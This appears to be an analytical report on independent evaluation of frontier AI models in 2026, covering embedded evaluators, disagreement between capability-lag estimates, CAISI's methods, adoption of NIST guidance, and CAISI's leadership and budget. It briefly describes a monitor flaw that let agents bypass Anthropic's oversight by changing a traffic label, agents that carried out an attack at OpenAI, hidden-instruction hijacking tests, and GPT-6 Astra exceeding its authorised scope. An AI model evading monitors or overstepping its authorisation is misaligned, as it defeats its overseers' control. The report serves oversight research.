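An evaluator's independence depends on control and access as well as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who designs the test, who controls the computers and access to the model, and whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the work. It recommends written access terms that last several years. It also applies these questions to Kenya's part in a joint test of agents by several countries. Kenya's evaluators had access through the exercise, but the public record doesn't give the length of that access or any terms for renewing it. An evaluator in that position may be unable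 to check the result a month later, even with no stake in the outcome.

The European Union is working on the same problem. Its AI Office asked experts in June for advice on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### Embedded evaluators

Much of a developer's work stays hidden even from outsiders with generous access to the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't test by sending questions to a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but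 its argument holds for any outside tester.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found a flaw that no benchmark score would have revealed. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could bypass it by altering a single setting that changed the label.

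The second case was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could resolve open questions. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR's account of the attacking agents' motives is the best available from outside OpenAI, but METR saw only part of the evidence and outsiders can't fully check the account.

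On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It includes a looser pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

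Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly object to a cut without disclosing what was removed.

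The last term makes the arrangement much easier for readers to trust, because they will know if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the researchers don't routinely see material in the restricted categories, and METR can't object to the removal of something it doesn't know about. Clubic also says the embedded team must keep its work from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents those colleagues from giving a second opinion.

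Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If Anthropic allowed seven favourable reviews from this lowest tier and blocked three critical ones, readers would see only the favourable ones. A published review is therefore more useful if it states its author's tier.

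Security specialists disagreed about the value of the METR team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs considered it a real step, but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. METR's trouble with the volume of material at OpenAI supports Krell. Six people can still examine a few important systems thoroughly, as one person did in March, provided METR states which systems it left out.

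OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices and welcomes the work, but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen the access later.

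Charnock and colleagues offer a standard for judging both programmes. They recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether any cuts affect the conclusions. They say the developer should then publish which recommendations it will adopt. Anthropic's terms with METR already meet much of the standard for editorial control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, showing that the claim "our monitors cover all internal agents" is false would be more useful than a general judgement that monitoring is adequate, because a later evaluator could check whether the developer had fixed the problem.

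## Do different evaluators reach the same result on the same model?

If evaluators' methods agreed, they would get similar results on the same model. Chinese open-weight models are a good test because anyone can download and run exactly the same model. Several organisations have estimated how many months the best of these models trail the leading American ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the estimates range from about two months to more than eight.

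### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but put it about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, with these results for V4 Pro and two American models:

| Field | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
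| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

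CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is "semi-private", which means a few outside companies may have seen the puzzles.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. For agent tests, it used the standard agent in UK AISI's Inspect software, with a budget of 500,000 or 1 million "weighted" tokens. The weighting counts output tokens in full and text that the agent reads at a much lower rate.

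CAISI then turned the scores into a lag in three steps:

1. It estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task with item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology benchmarks. As in NIST's mixed model, the log-odds of success are the capability minus the difficulty.

 The data came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. Each field had equal weight, as did each benchmark within a field.

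2. It converted capability to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% interval of 28 points either way, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

3. It compared V4 Pro with earlier American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

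### Other estimates of the lag

In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closest American models but doesn't state a lag in months. GLM-5.2 was closest overall to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, and closest in hacking to Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier.

UK AISI tested both Chinese models only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, based on 70 short tasks and cyber ranges such as "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack. Each model had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

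Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. It took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, rather than a single model, and found an average lag of four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's general index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which is only 3.4 months older.

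| Evaluator | Model | Test | Closest US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
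| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model each day | General index | Varies | 4 on average |

### Agreement on hacking

CAISI and UK AISI agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking skills. Both found Opus 4.6 to be the closest match, even though they used different tasks and token budgets. UK AISI repeated its comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, and Opus 4.6 was still the closest match. A larger budget can raise every model's score and still leave the models' relative positions much the same.

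The agreement covers only short tasks and isolated skills. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The testing company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model did best on short technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research. V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on that range is longer than UK AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them, and a stall doesn't show whether the agent lacked a hacking skill or lost track of its plan.

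Which model scores higher can depend on the hacking skill being tested. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed Claude Mythos Preview on UK AISI's isolated expert tasks. CAISI also found GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on capture-the-flag challenges, by 70.5% to 65.6%, though that gap could be chance. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack, Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7%. An evaluator that ran only one of these tests could disagree with CAISI about which model was better at hacking.

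### Why the general estimates differ

CAISI's overall figure depends heavily on three benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but by no more than 7 on the other six. CTF-Archive is the only hacking benchmark and ARC-AGI-2 the only one for abstract reasoning, so each carries as much weight as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. The average gap in raw scores is 20 points when calculated by field and 14 when calculated over the nine benchmarks. Neither weighting is wrong, but both averages are of little use to a buyer who wants help with mathematics.

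The measured lag may also be longer when test questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, used about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. These ranges fit CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four. Developers of open models may train more on questions that resemble the public tests. The post mentions another possible cause. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. CAISI largely avoided this problem by hosting the models itself and checking that it could reproduce the developers' published results.

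Differences in protocol also affect scores, but they probably affect the lag less. A commenter on the post pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were each about 6 points below the official ones. CAISI averages the results differently from the benchmark's developers. Its SWE-bench Verified scores also tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. If a protocol lowers every model's score by a similar amount, comparisons between models can still agree.

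Epoch AI's way of measuring time is a more important difference. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one, which can be months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and on Epoch AI's index it appears to have kept the lead until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The same match would therefore put V4 Pro over eight months behind by CAISI's method, but only about five by Epoch AI's.

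Epoch AI also has a lenient rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. It repeatedly resamples its benchmark data, and the open model needs to come out ahead in only 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than that of the model it is compared with, the average lag would be six months. Noisier data make the lag look shorter under the lenient rule, because a tie is harder to rule out. Together with the different starting date, this rule could explain the whole difference between four months and eight.

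Sampling error in CAISI's capability score is much too small to explain why evaluators reach different results. The frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points of sampling error equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks, weights and starting date matters far more, and the interval around the score doesn't account for any of these choices.

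Evaluators also disagree about the trend. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap had grown from three months to four. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* then described this as a gap "in intelligence", although the figure covers only hacking. UK AISI warns readers not to extend its hacking results to other abilities. Tom's Hardware also mentions a forecast that the lag could reach nine months if restrictions on chips and on copying American models slow the Chinese companies down.

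### CAISI's reports and its own guidance

The two reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 follow much of NIST AI 800-2, but fall short in places:

| Practice | What CAISI did | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Purpose | Set out the scope of the GLM-5.2 report | Defined "overall capabilities" only through its list of benchmarks |
| 1.2 Benchmarks | Chose the V4 Pro tests before seeing results; included unseen questions | Kept SWE-bench Verified and three nearly saturated mathematics tests |
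| 2.1 Protocol | Controlled scaffolds and token budgets across models | Used small budgets by UK AISI's standards |
| 2.2 Code | Used Inspect's standard agent | Kept PortBench private |
| 2.3 Running the test | Recorded the hardware, settings and reasoning levels | Ran only part of CTF-Archive on V4 Pro and estimated the rest |
| 2.4 Debugging | Reproduced some of the developers' scores | Didn't mention checking transcripts for cheating |
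| 3.1 Statistics | Gave intervals for the capability scores | Gave no interval for the eight-month lag |
| 3.2 Sharing | Published scores and most settings | Published no item-level results or transcripts |
| 3.3 Claims | Wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open model | Reduced uneven results for V4 Pro to one headline number |

CAISI's most surprising choice was to use SWE-bench Verified in both reports, since OpenAI had abandoned it in February over faulty checks and contamination. CAISI would have lost little by leaving it out, because it is only one of two software tests, and the other, PortBench, shows a much larger gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

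The GLM-5.2 report also shows the conflict between elicitation and comparability. CAISI used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The scores listed for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are the same as in May, so CAISI probably didn't retest those models with the new prompt. GLM-5.2's near-perfect mathematics scores are good evidence of what it can do, but they don't show that it would beat the other models if they all had the same help.

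Some of the error estimates look too small. ExploitBench has 41 tasks with 16 possible milestones each, and CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score as 21.4% with an error of 0.9 points. Treating every milestone as independent, over three runs, would give almost exactly that figure:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.786}{41 \times 16 \times 3}} \approx 0.009.$$

The number of runs is a guess, but the published errors for the other three models fit it too. Milestones within a task depend on one another, since a model that can't crash the program is unlikely to take control of it, so Miller's correction for questions that come in groups would give a larger error.

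### Criticism of CAISI as a judge of foreign rivals

CAISI assesses Chinese models and is part of a government that wants American models to win. Its mandate, as given in CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, refers to "adversary" systems. It also directs the centre to represent US interests abroad and help ensure US dominance of international standards, and makes it the American industry's main contact for testing. These duties give CAISI an interest in finding that American models lead.

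The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* makes this criticism of the V4 Pro report and says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, where the gap widens, with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. The choice of units may explain part of this, because when progress speeds up, a model that stays eight months behind falls further behind in points.

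*Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian news report, says critics found CAISI's method "convenient". It objects that nobody can reproduce the result because two of the nine benchmarks are closed, and that the gaps are largest on those two. The complaint about reproducibility is fair, but the report gives CTF-Archive as its example of a closed test. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, and the gap there is larger than on either private test, so secrecy alone doesn't explain V4 Pro's weak results. CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also harder than most of the others, which leaves more room for models to differ.

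The Russian report also criticises CAISI's cost comparison. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI found a far larger saving, $0.28 per task against $12.50, because it compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a large and expensive model. CAISI's filter makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model at a given level of ability, but it doesn't show how much cheaper V4 Pro is than the larger American models.

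In its V4 Pro report, CAISI answers part of the criticism by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This rules out choosing tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but CAISI could still have preferred the kinds of test on which Chinese models are usually weak.

CAISI's findings don't always favour American companies. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost, performance and security, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests. CAISI also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried (instructions hidden in emails or documents) succeeded against GLM-5.2, and its estimate of that model's hacking skills was no harsher than UK AISI's. Britain is an American ally, so that agreement isn't fully independent, but it is better evidence than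 CAISI's assurance alone. CAISI could better answer its critics by publishing item-level results for the public benchmarks, since anyone with enough computing power could then download V4 Pro and check them.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI have also tested a Chinese model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and before it had published the weights. The institutes ran only two hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted:

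| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is a better measure of the gap.

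The institutes don't say who ran which test. CAISI had used ExploitBench in its GLM-5.2 report, and "The Last Ones" belongs to UK AISI, so each institute probably contributed its own test. They used CAISI's method for estimating capability to combine the results. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider interval than the other models' estimates because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The joint report contains no disagreements between the institutes, but it can't show that they would have agreed if each had tested the model without seeing the other's results. Agreement between the two tests is still useful because they measure different skills. Both put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the American leaders.

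GLM-5.2 was tested more than once, which gives a small check on repeatability. It reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" in both UK AISI's earlier test and the joint one. On ExploitBench, it scored 24% in the joint report and 21.4% in CAISI's own report, published six days earlier. With an error of 0.9 percentage points on each score, that difference would be borderline significant. But the milestones aren't independent, which suggests the true errors are larger. If so, the difference could easily be due to chance.

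### GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Evaluators can also agree closely on a single score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis got 60% in its own run. The 2.1-point difference is no sign of bias, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would benefit from a low score for Astra. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of a score near 60% would be about 5 points.

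Evaluators reach such agreement more easily when they use the same benchmark and similar scaffolds. Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart, mostly because of the harness. The matching Terminal-Bench scores make it less likely that either evaluator ran the test incorrectly, but faulty checks or contaminated tasks would affect both scores alike.

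## Who has adopted the guidance without being made to?

Citations of the draft NIST AI 800-2 are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how organisations test models. An organisation can cite the draft without changing its methods. Others may follow it without citing it, or may have tested models in the recommended way for years before CAISI wrote any guidance.

### Citing, using and having done it anyway

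The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has cited the draft of NIST AI 800-2 and considers its own principles for sharing evaluation results consistent with it. That doesn't show that the institute adopted the guidance, since two institutes can reach the same principles separately.

The National Fair Housing Alliance used CAISI's draft guidance to test language models that recommend homes. It did so while preparing a comment for CAISI, so this doesn't show that it would choose the same guidance for routine tests.

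METR and Anthropic were already doing some of what CAISI recommends. In 2024, METR told evaluators to keep tuning separate from testing, and Miller, then at Anthropic, published his method for standard errors. If either organisation does these things today, it may not be because of CAISI's draft.

Much of what developers put in their system cards is open to the same doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a reason to state reasoning effort even without practice 3.2, because customers want to know which setting produced a score. A footnote citing NIST AI 800-2 or NIST AI 800-3 would show only that the developer knew of the document. A developer would give much stronger evidence of adoption if it began to publish something it had always withheld, such as item-level results, and named the guidance as its reason. Without a change of that kind, adoption by developers is unproven.

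### The International Network's list and guide

The best evidence of voluntary adoption comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published two documents on automated evaluations in 2026. The first, a list of key practices and open questions, came out on 13 February, two weeks after CAISI's draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) traces the list to CAISI's San Diego meeting in December and lists the draft among the efforts reflected in the consensus.

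The list is weak evidence of adoption. The members had reached a preliminary consensus before CAISI released its draft to the public, so they may have influenced the draft as much as it influenced them. NIST was also describing its own influence, and it said in the same announcement that CAISI would use the Network to advocate for US interests.

The Network's guide of July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is much better evidence. It came out nearly six months after the draft, and the Network acknowledges building on existing documents, "most notably including NIST AI 800-2". The main text names the draft ten times. It never names NIST AI 800-3, the statistical report. The credits run as follows:

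| Part of the guide | Sources the Network credits |
|---|---|
| Purpose and construct | NIST AI 800-2; a Singaporean starter kit for testing AI applications |
| Choice of benchmarks | NIST AI 800-2 |
| Principles for the protocol | NIST AI 800-2 |
| Elicitation | NIST AI 800-2 and UK AISI |
| Larger token budgets | UK AISI |
| Number of attempts and choice of grader | NIST AI 800-2; the Singaporean starter kit |
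| Evaluation code | NIST AI 800-2 |
| Analysis of logs | The joint paper by UK AISI, CAISI and others; a second paper on log analysis |
| Cheating | CAISI's research on its own transcripts |

Most of these credits only refer readers to the other document for more detail, which doesn't prove that the Network took the passage from it. The structure is stronger evidence. The guide covers CAISI's first two stages in the same order, and it takes three of the four principles in practice 2.1 (comparability, external validity and cost control) directly from the draft.

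The Network treats the fourth principle, performance optimization, differently. It gives this principle its own section but calls it "capability elicitation", noting that CAISI uses another name. The section draws on UK AISI's protocol for how to divide up the test items. If using CAISI's terms is a sign of its influence, this choice is evidence against that influence, because the Network kept the term that UK AISI and METR already used.

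Some of the advice is not credited to either institute. For instance, the Network warns that a hosting company may serve a weakened copy of a model, perhaps because it has stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save money (*quantisation*). It advises evaluators to run a few exploratory items first and investigate if the results differ substantially from published scores. It also wants them to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, since automation favours abilities that software can easily score. If a language model does the grading, the Network advises having people check a representative sample of its marks.

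NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, and the United States is one of its ten members, so the guide is partly a case of CAISI endorsing its own work. The other nine members presumably had to accept the text too. At least two of them had alternatives, Britain with its elicitation protocol and Singapore with its starter kit, but they used these to add to CAISI's structure rather than replace it.

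### What the Network left out

The guide stops after debugging, the last practice in CAISI's second stage. It doesn't cover interpreting results or most of what CAISI includes under practices 3.1 to 3.3. Its advice to report standard errors or confidence intervals is one sentence in a list of common problems. It has no equivalent of practice 3.3, on qualified claims, though the Network does say that a precise definition of the construct limits what an evaluator can claim later. An evaluator could follow every step of the guide, find that a model repairs 60% of small faulty programs, and still claim that the model is ready to maintain a bank's software.

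The Network also excludes several types of test:

- Agentic evaluations.
- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- Human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search. The Network points to advice from the research organisation RAND.
- Red-team tests, in which people or software try to defeat a model's safeguards.
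- Expert capability assessments, which need specialists to judge whether a model works at a professional level.
- Open-world evaluations, an emerging field for which the Network refers readers to other researchers.

These exclusions cover most of the tests that governments care about. UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks involve agents. OpenAI tested propensity when it measured how often GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope, and an uplift study would directly measure how much a model helps a novice with chemistry. The Network has therefore spread CAISI's advice mainly for ordinary capability tests, which it chose because new third-party evaluators are likely to start with them.

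Evaluators who learn CAISI's practices from the Network may not know where they came from. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends the Network's guide to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The summary mentions the contribution of Australia's AI Safety Institute but doesn't mention NIST. An Australian firm could follow six of CAISI's nine practices and cite only the Network, so counting citations of NIST AI 800-2 would understate its reach.

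However, the Network wrote a guide rather than running a test. Its members used the draft, which shows that specialists in other governments found it sound enough to build on. This doesn't show whether third-party evaluators changed how they work, and some may not be able to afford to. The Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first.

### Inspect and the flow of practice towards CAISI

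UK AISI spreads its practices through software as well as documents. The International Network's guide recommends UK AISI's Inspect tool for finding benchmarks, writing modular code and running tests. Each time, it also names Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore.

Suppose a small firm installs Inspect to test a customer-service model and picks a benchmark that comes with the software. Inspect queries the model, handles errors, records the results and calculates a standard error. The firm has now followed parts of practices 2.2, 2.3 and 3.1, possibly without having read any guidance. Software spreads recommended practices more reliably than a document does, because evaluators who accept the defaults follow the practices and have to do extra work to avoid them.

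Software can implement only part of CAISI's advice. The firm still has to judge whether a benchmark suits its purpose, and it may skip that step when it can run the benchmark with one command. Shared software also spreads mistakes, such as a wrong answer key in a bundled benchmark, to everyone who uses it.

Any practices that spread through Inspect did not start with NIST AI 800-2. In 2024, more than a year before the draft, Miller described how the software calculated standard errors. CAISI, the American centre, uses Inspect itself and adopted the British software's default agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro.

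CAISI has also adopted practices from companies and other evaluators. It now runs its coding tests offline, as other evaluators already did. Scale AI supplied DualChem, which Scale's head of policy described to FedScoop as giving the government "another tool on how to assess AI risk". Advice drawn from working evaluators is more likely to be practical, so this borrowing isn't a weakness in the guidance.

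### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST has another channel for voluntary adoption in its AI consortium. According to NIST, more than 280 organisations came together when it announced the group in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, widened its remit to include innovation and adoption, and invited new members. NIST announced six task groups, of which four bear most directly on evaluation:

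- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most.
- The AI TEVV Zero Draft group prepares texts on testing for private-sector standards committees to develop.
- AI Documentation Cards produces templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- Chemical and Biological Security, which NIST is reviving from the old consortium, shares ideas about evaluation in those two fields.

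The other two groups support NIST's programme for assessing AI risks and impacts, and research into the flaws of language models used for intelligence analysis. None of the six descriptions includes revising NIST AI 800-2 or helping members apply it.

The consortium has already contributed to one piece of guidance. MeriTalk describes NIST's plans for a Task Group 8 on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Executive Gov reports that members of the group gave feedback on the October practices for handling incidents. The members were advising the government on what to recommend, and may or may not follow the guidance themselves.

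Membership in NIST's AI consortium is poor evidence that an organisation has adopted the guidance. More than 280 organisations joined the consortium, which covers AI safety and measurement, more than two years before CAISI drafted NIST AI 800-2. NIST expected the group, since renamed, to resume work "in earnest" only in August 2026. Members sign a research agreement, but NIST's description of the agreement mentions no requirement to test models in a particular way.

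The rules on publicity also make the consortium's influence hard to trace. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives a fixed statement that members may make about their participation and forbids them to go beyond it. They can repost NIST's announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The rules limit what members say about the consortium, so a developer could still cite NIST AI 800-2 in a system card, but it couldn't easily explain that a task group discussion had led it to change its tests.

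### CAISI's directors and budget

Voluntary guidance needs an author that evaluators expect to maintain it. CAISI has had an unstable year:

| 2026 | Leadership and oversight | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| April | A new director leaves within days; his successor stays about three months | |
| May | The White House has CAISI withdraw an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
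| June | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | |
| July | The second director, Chris Fall, resigns | Assessments of GLM-5.2 (17 July) and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3 (23 July) |
| August | Congress starts asking why the reports have stopped | |
| October | The head of NIST is acting director | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA (16 October) |
| November | Former officials say that staff informally report to the White House | |

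The first of the two directors had been a researcher at Anthropic. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Fall's departure on 21 July.

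Both changes came after the comment period for NIST AI 800-2 closed, when CAISI needed to decide what to do about the objections. They may have delayed a final version, though revising a technical draft can take a long time even when the director doesn't change.

CAISI's funding is a longer-standing problem. In an article of 8 November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year. PBS News published the article as *AP sources* (2026), and La Nación published it as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The allocation is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

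Computing costs alone probably don't explain why CAISI does less. Running UK AISI's hacking tasks with ten prompts costs about $35,500 per model, so forty evaluations would cost $1.42 million, or 14% of CAISI's annual budget. The most expensive models would cost several times more, but staffing is probably the tighter limit. CAISI's small staff has to write private tests, read transcripts, answer comments on the draft and produce the further guidelines it has promised. It also advises the General Services Administration on evaluating models for federal use, as FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes.

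The difference in budgets helps explain why CAISI contributes written guidance and UK AISI contributes software. A few experienced people can write a good draft, and CAISI's $10 million is enough for that. Maintaining widely used software and a collection of simulated networks takes a larger team, which UK AISI can pay for. If evaluators come to depend on UK AISI's tools, CAISI's guidance will matter most on questions the software doesn't settle, such as what to test and what to claim.

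OpenAI wants CAISI to have more resources. It called for a stronger CAISI in a June policy blueprint, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's testing and its relationships with leading companies. A developer's support could encourage others to follow the guidance. OpenAI also has its own reasons to prefer a familiar civilian tester, since analysts told the *Journal* that security officials might slow releases.

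### What CAISI stopped publishing

According to the *Journal*'s sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop public assessments of models while the administration carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed the previous week. CAISI kept testing models privately. The sources saw a struggle over who would control model evaluation, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

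CAISI nevertheless published two assessments in July. Both concerned Chinese models, so the restriction may have applied only to American ones, or officials may have relaxed it temporarily. The centre's page isn't much help in settling this, because in late November NIST still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment there as the latest news, although CAISI had since published the Kimi K3 report and the October guidance.

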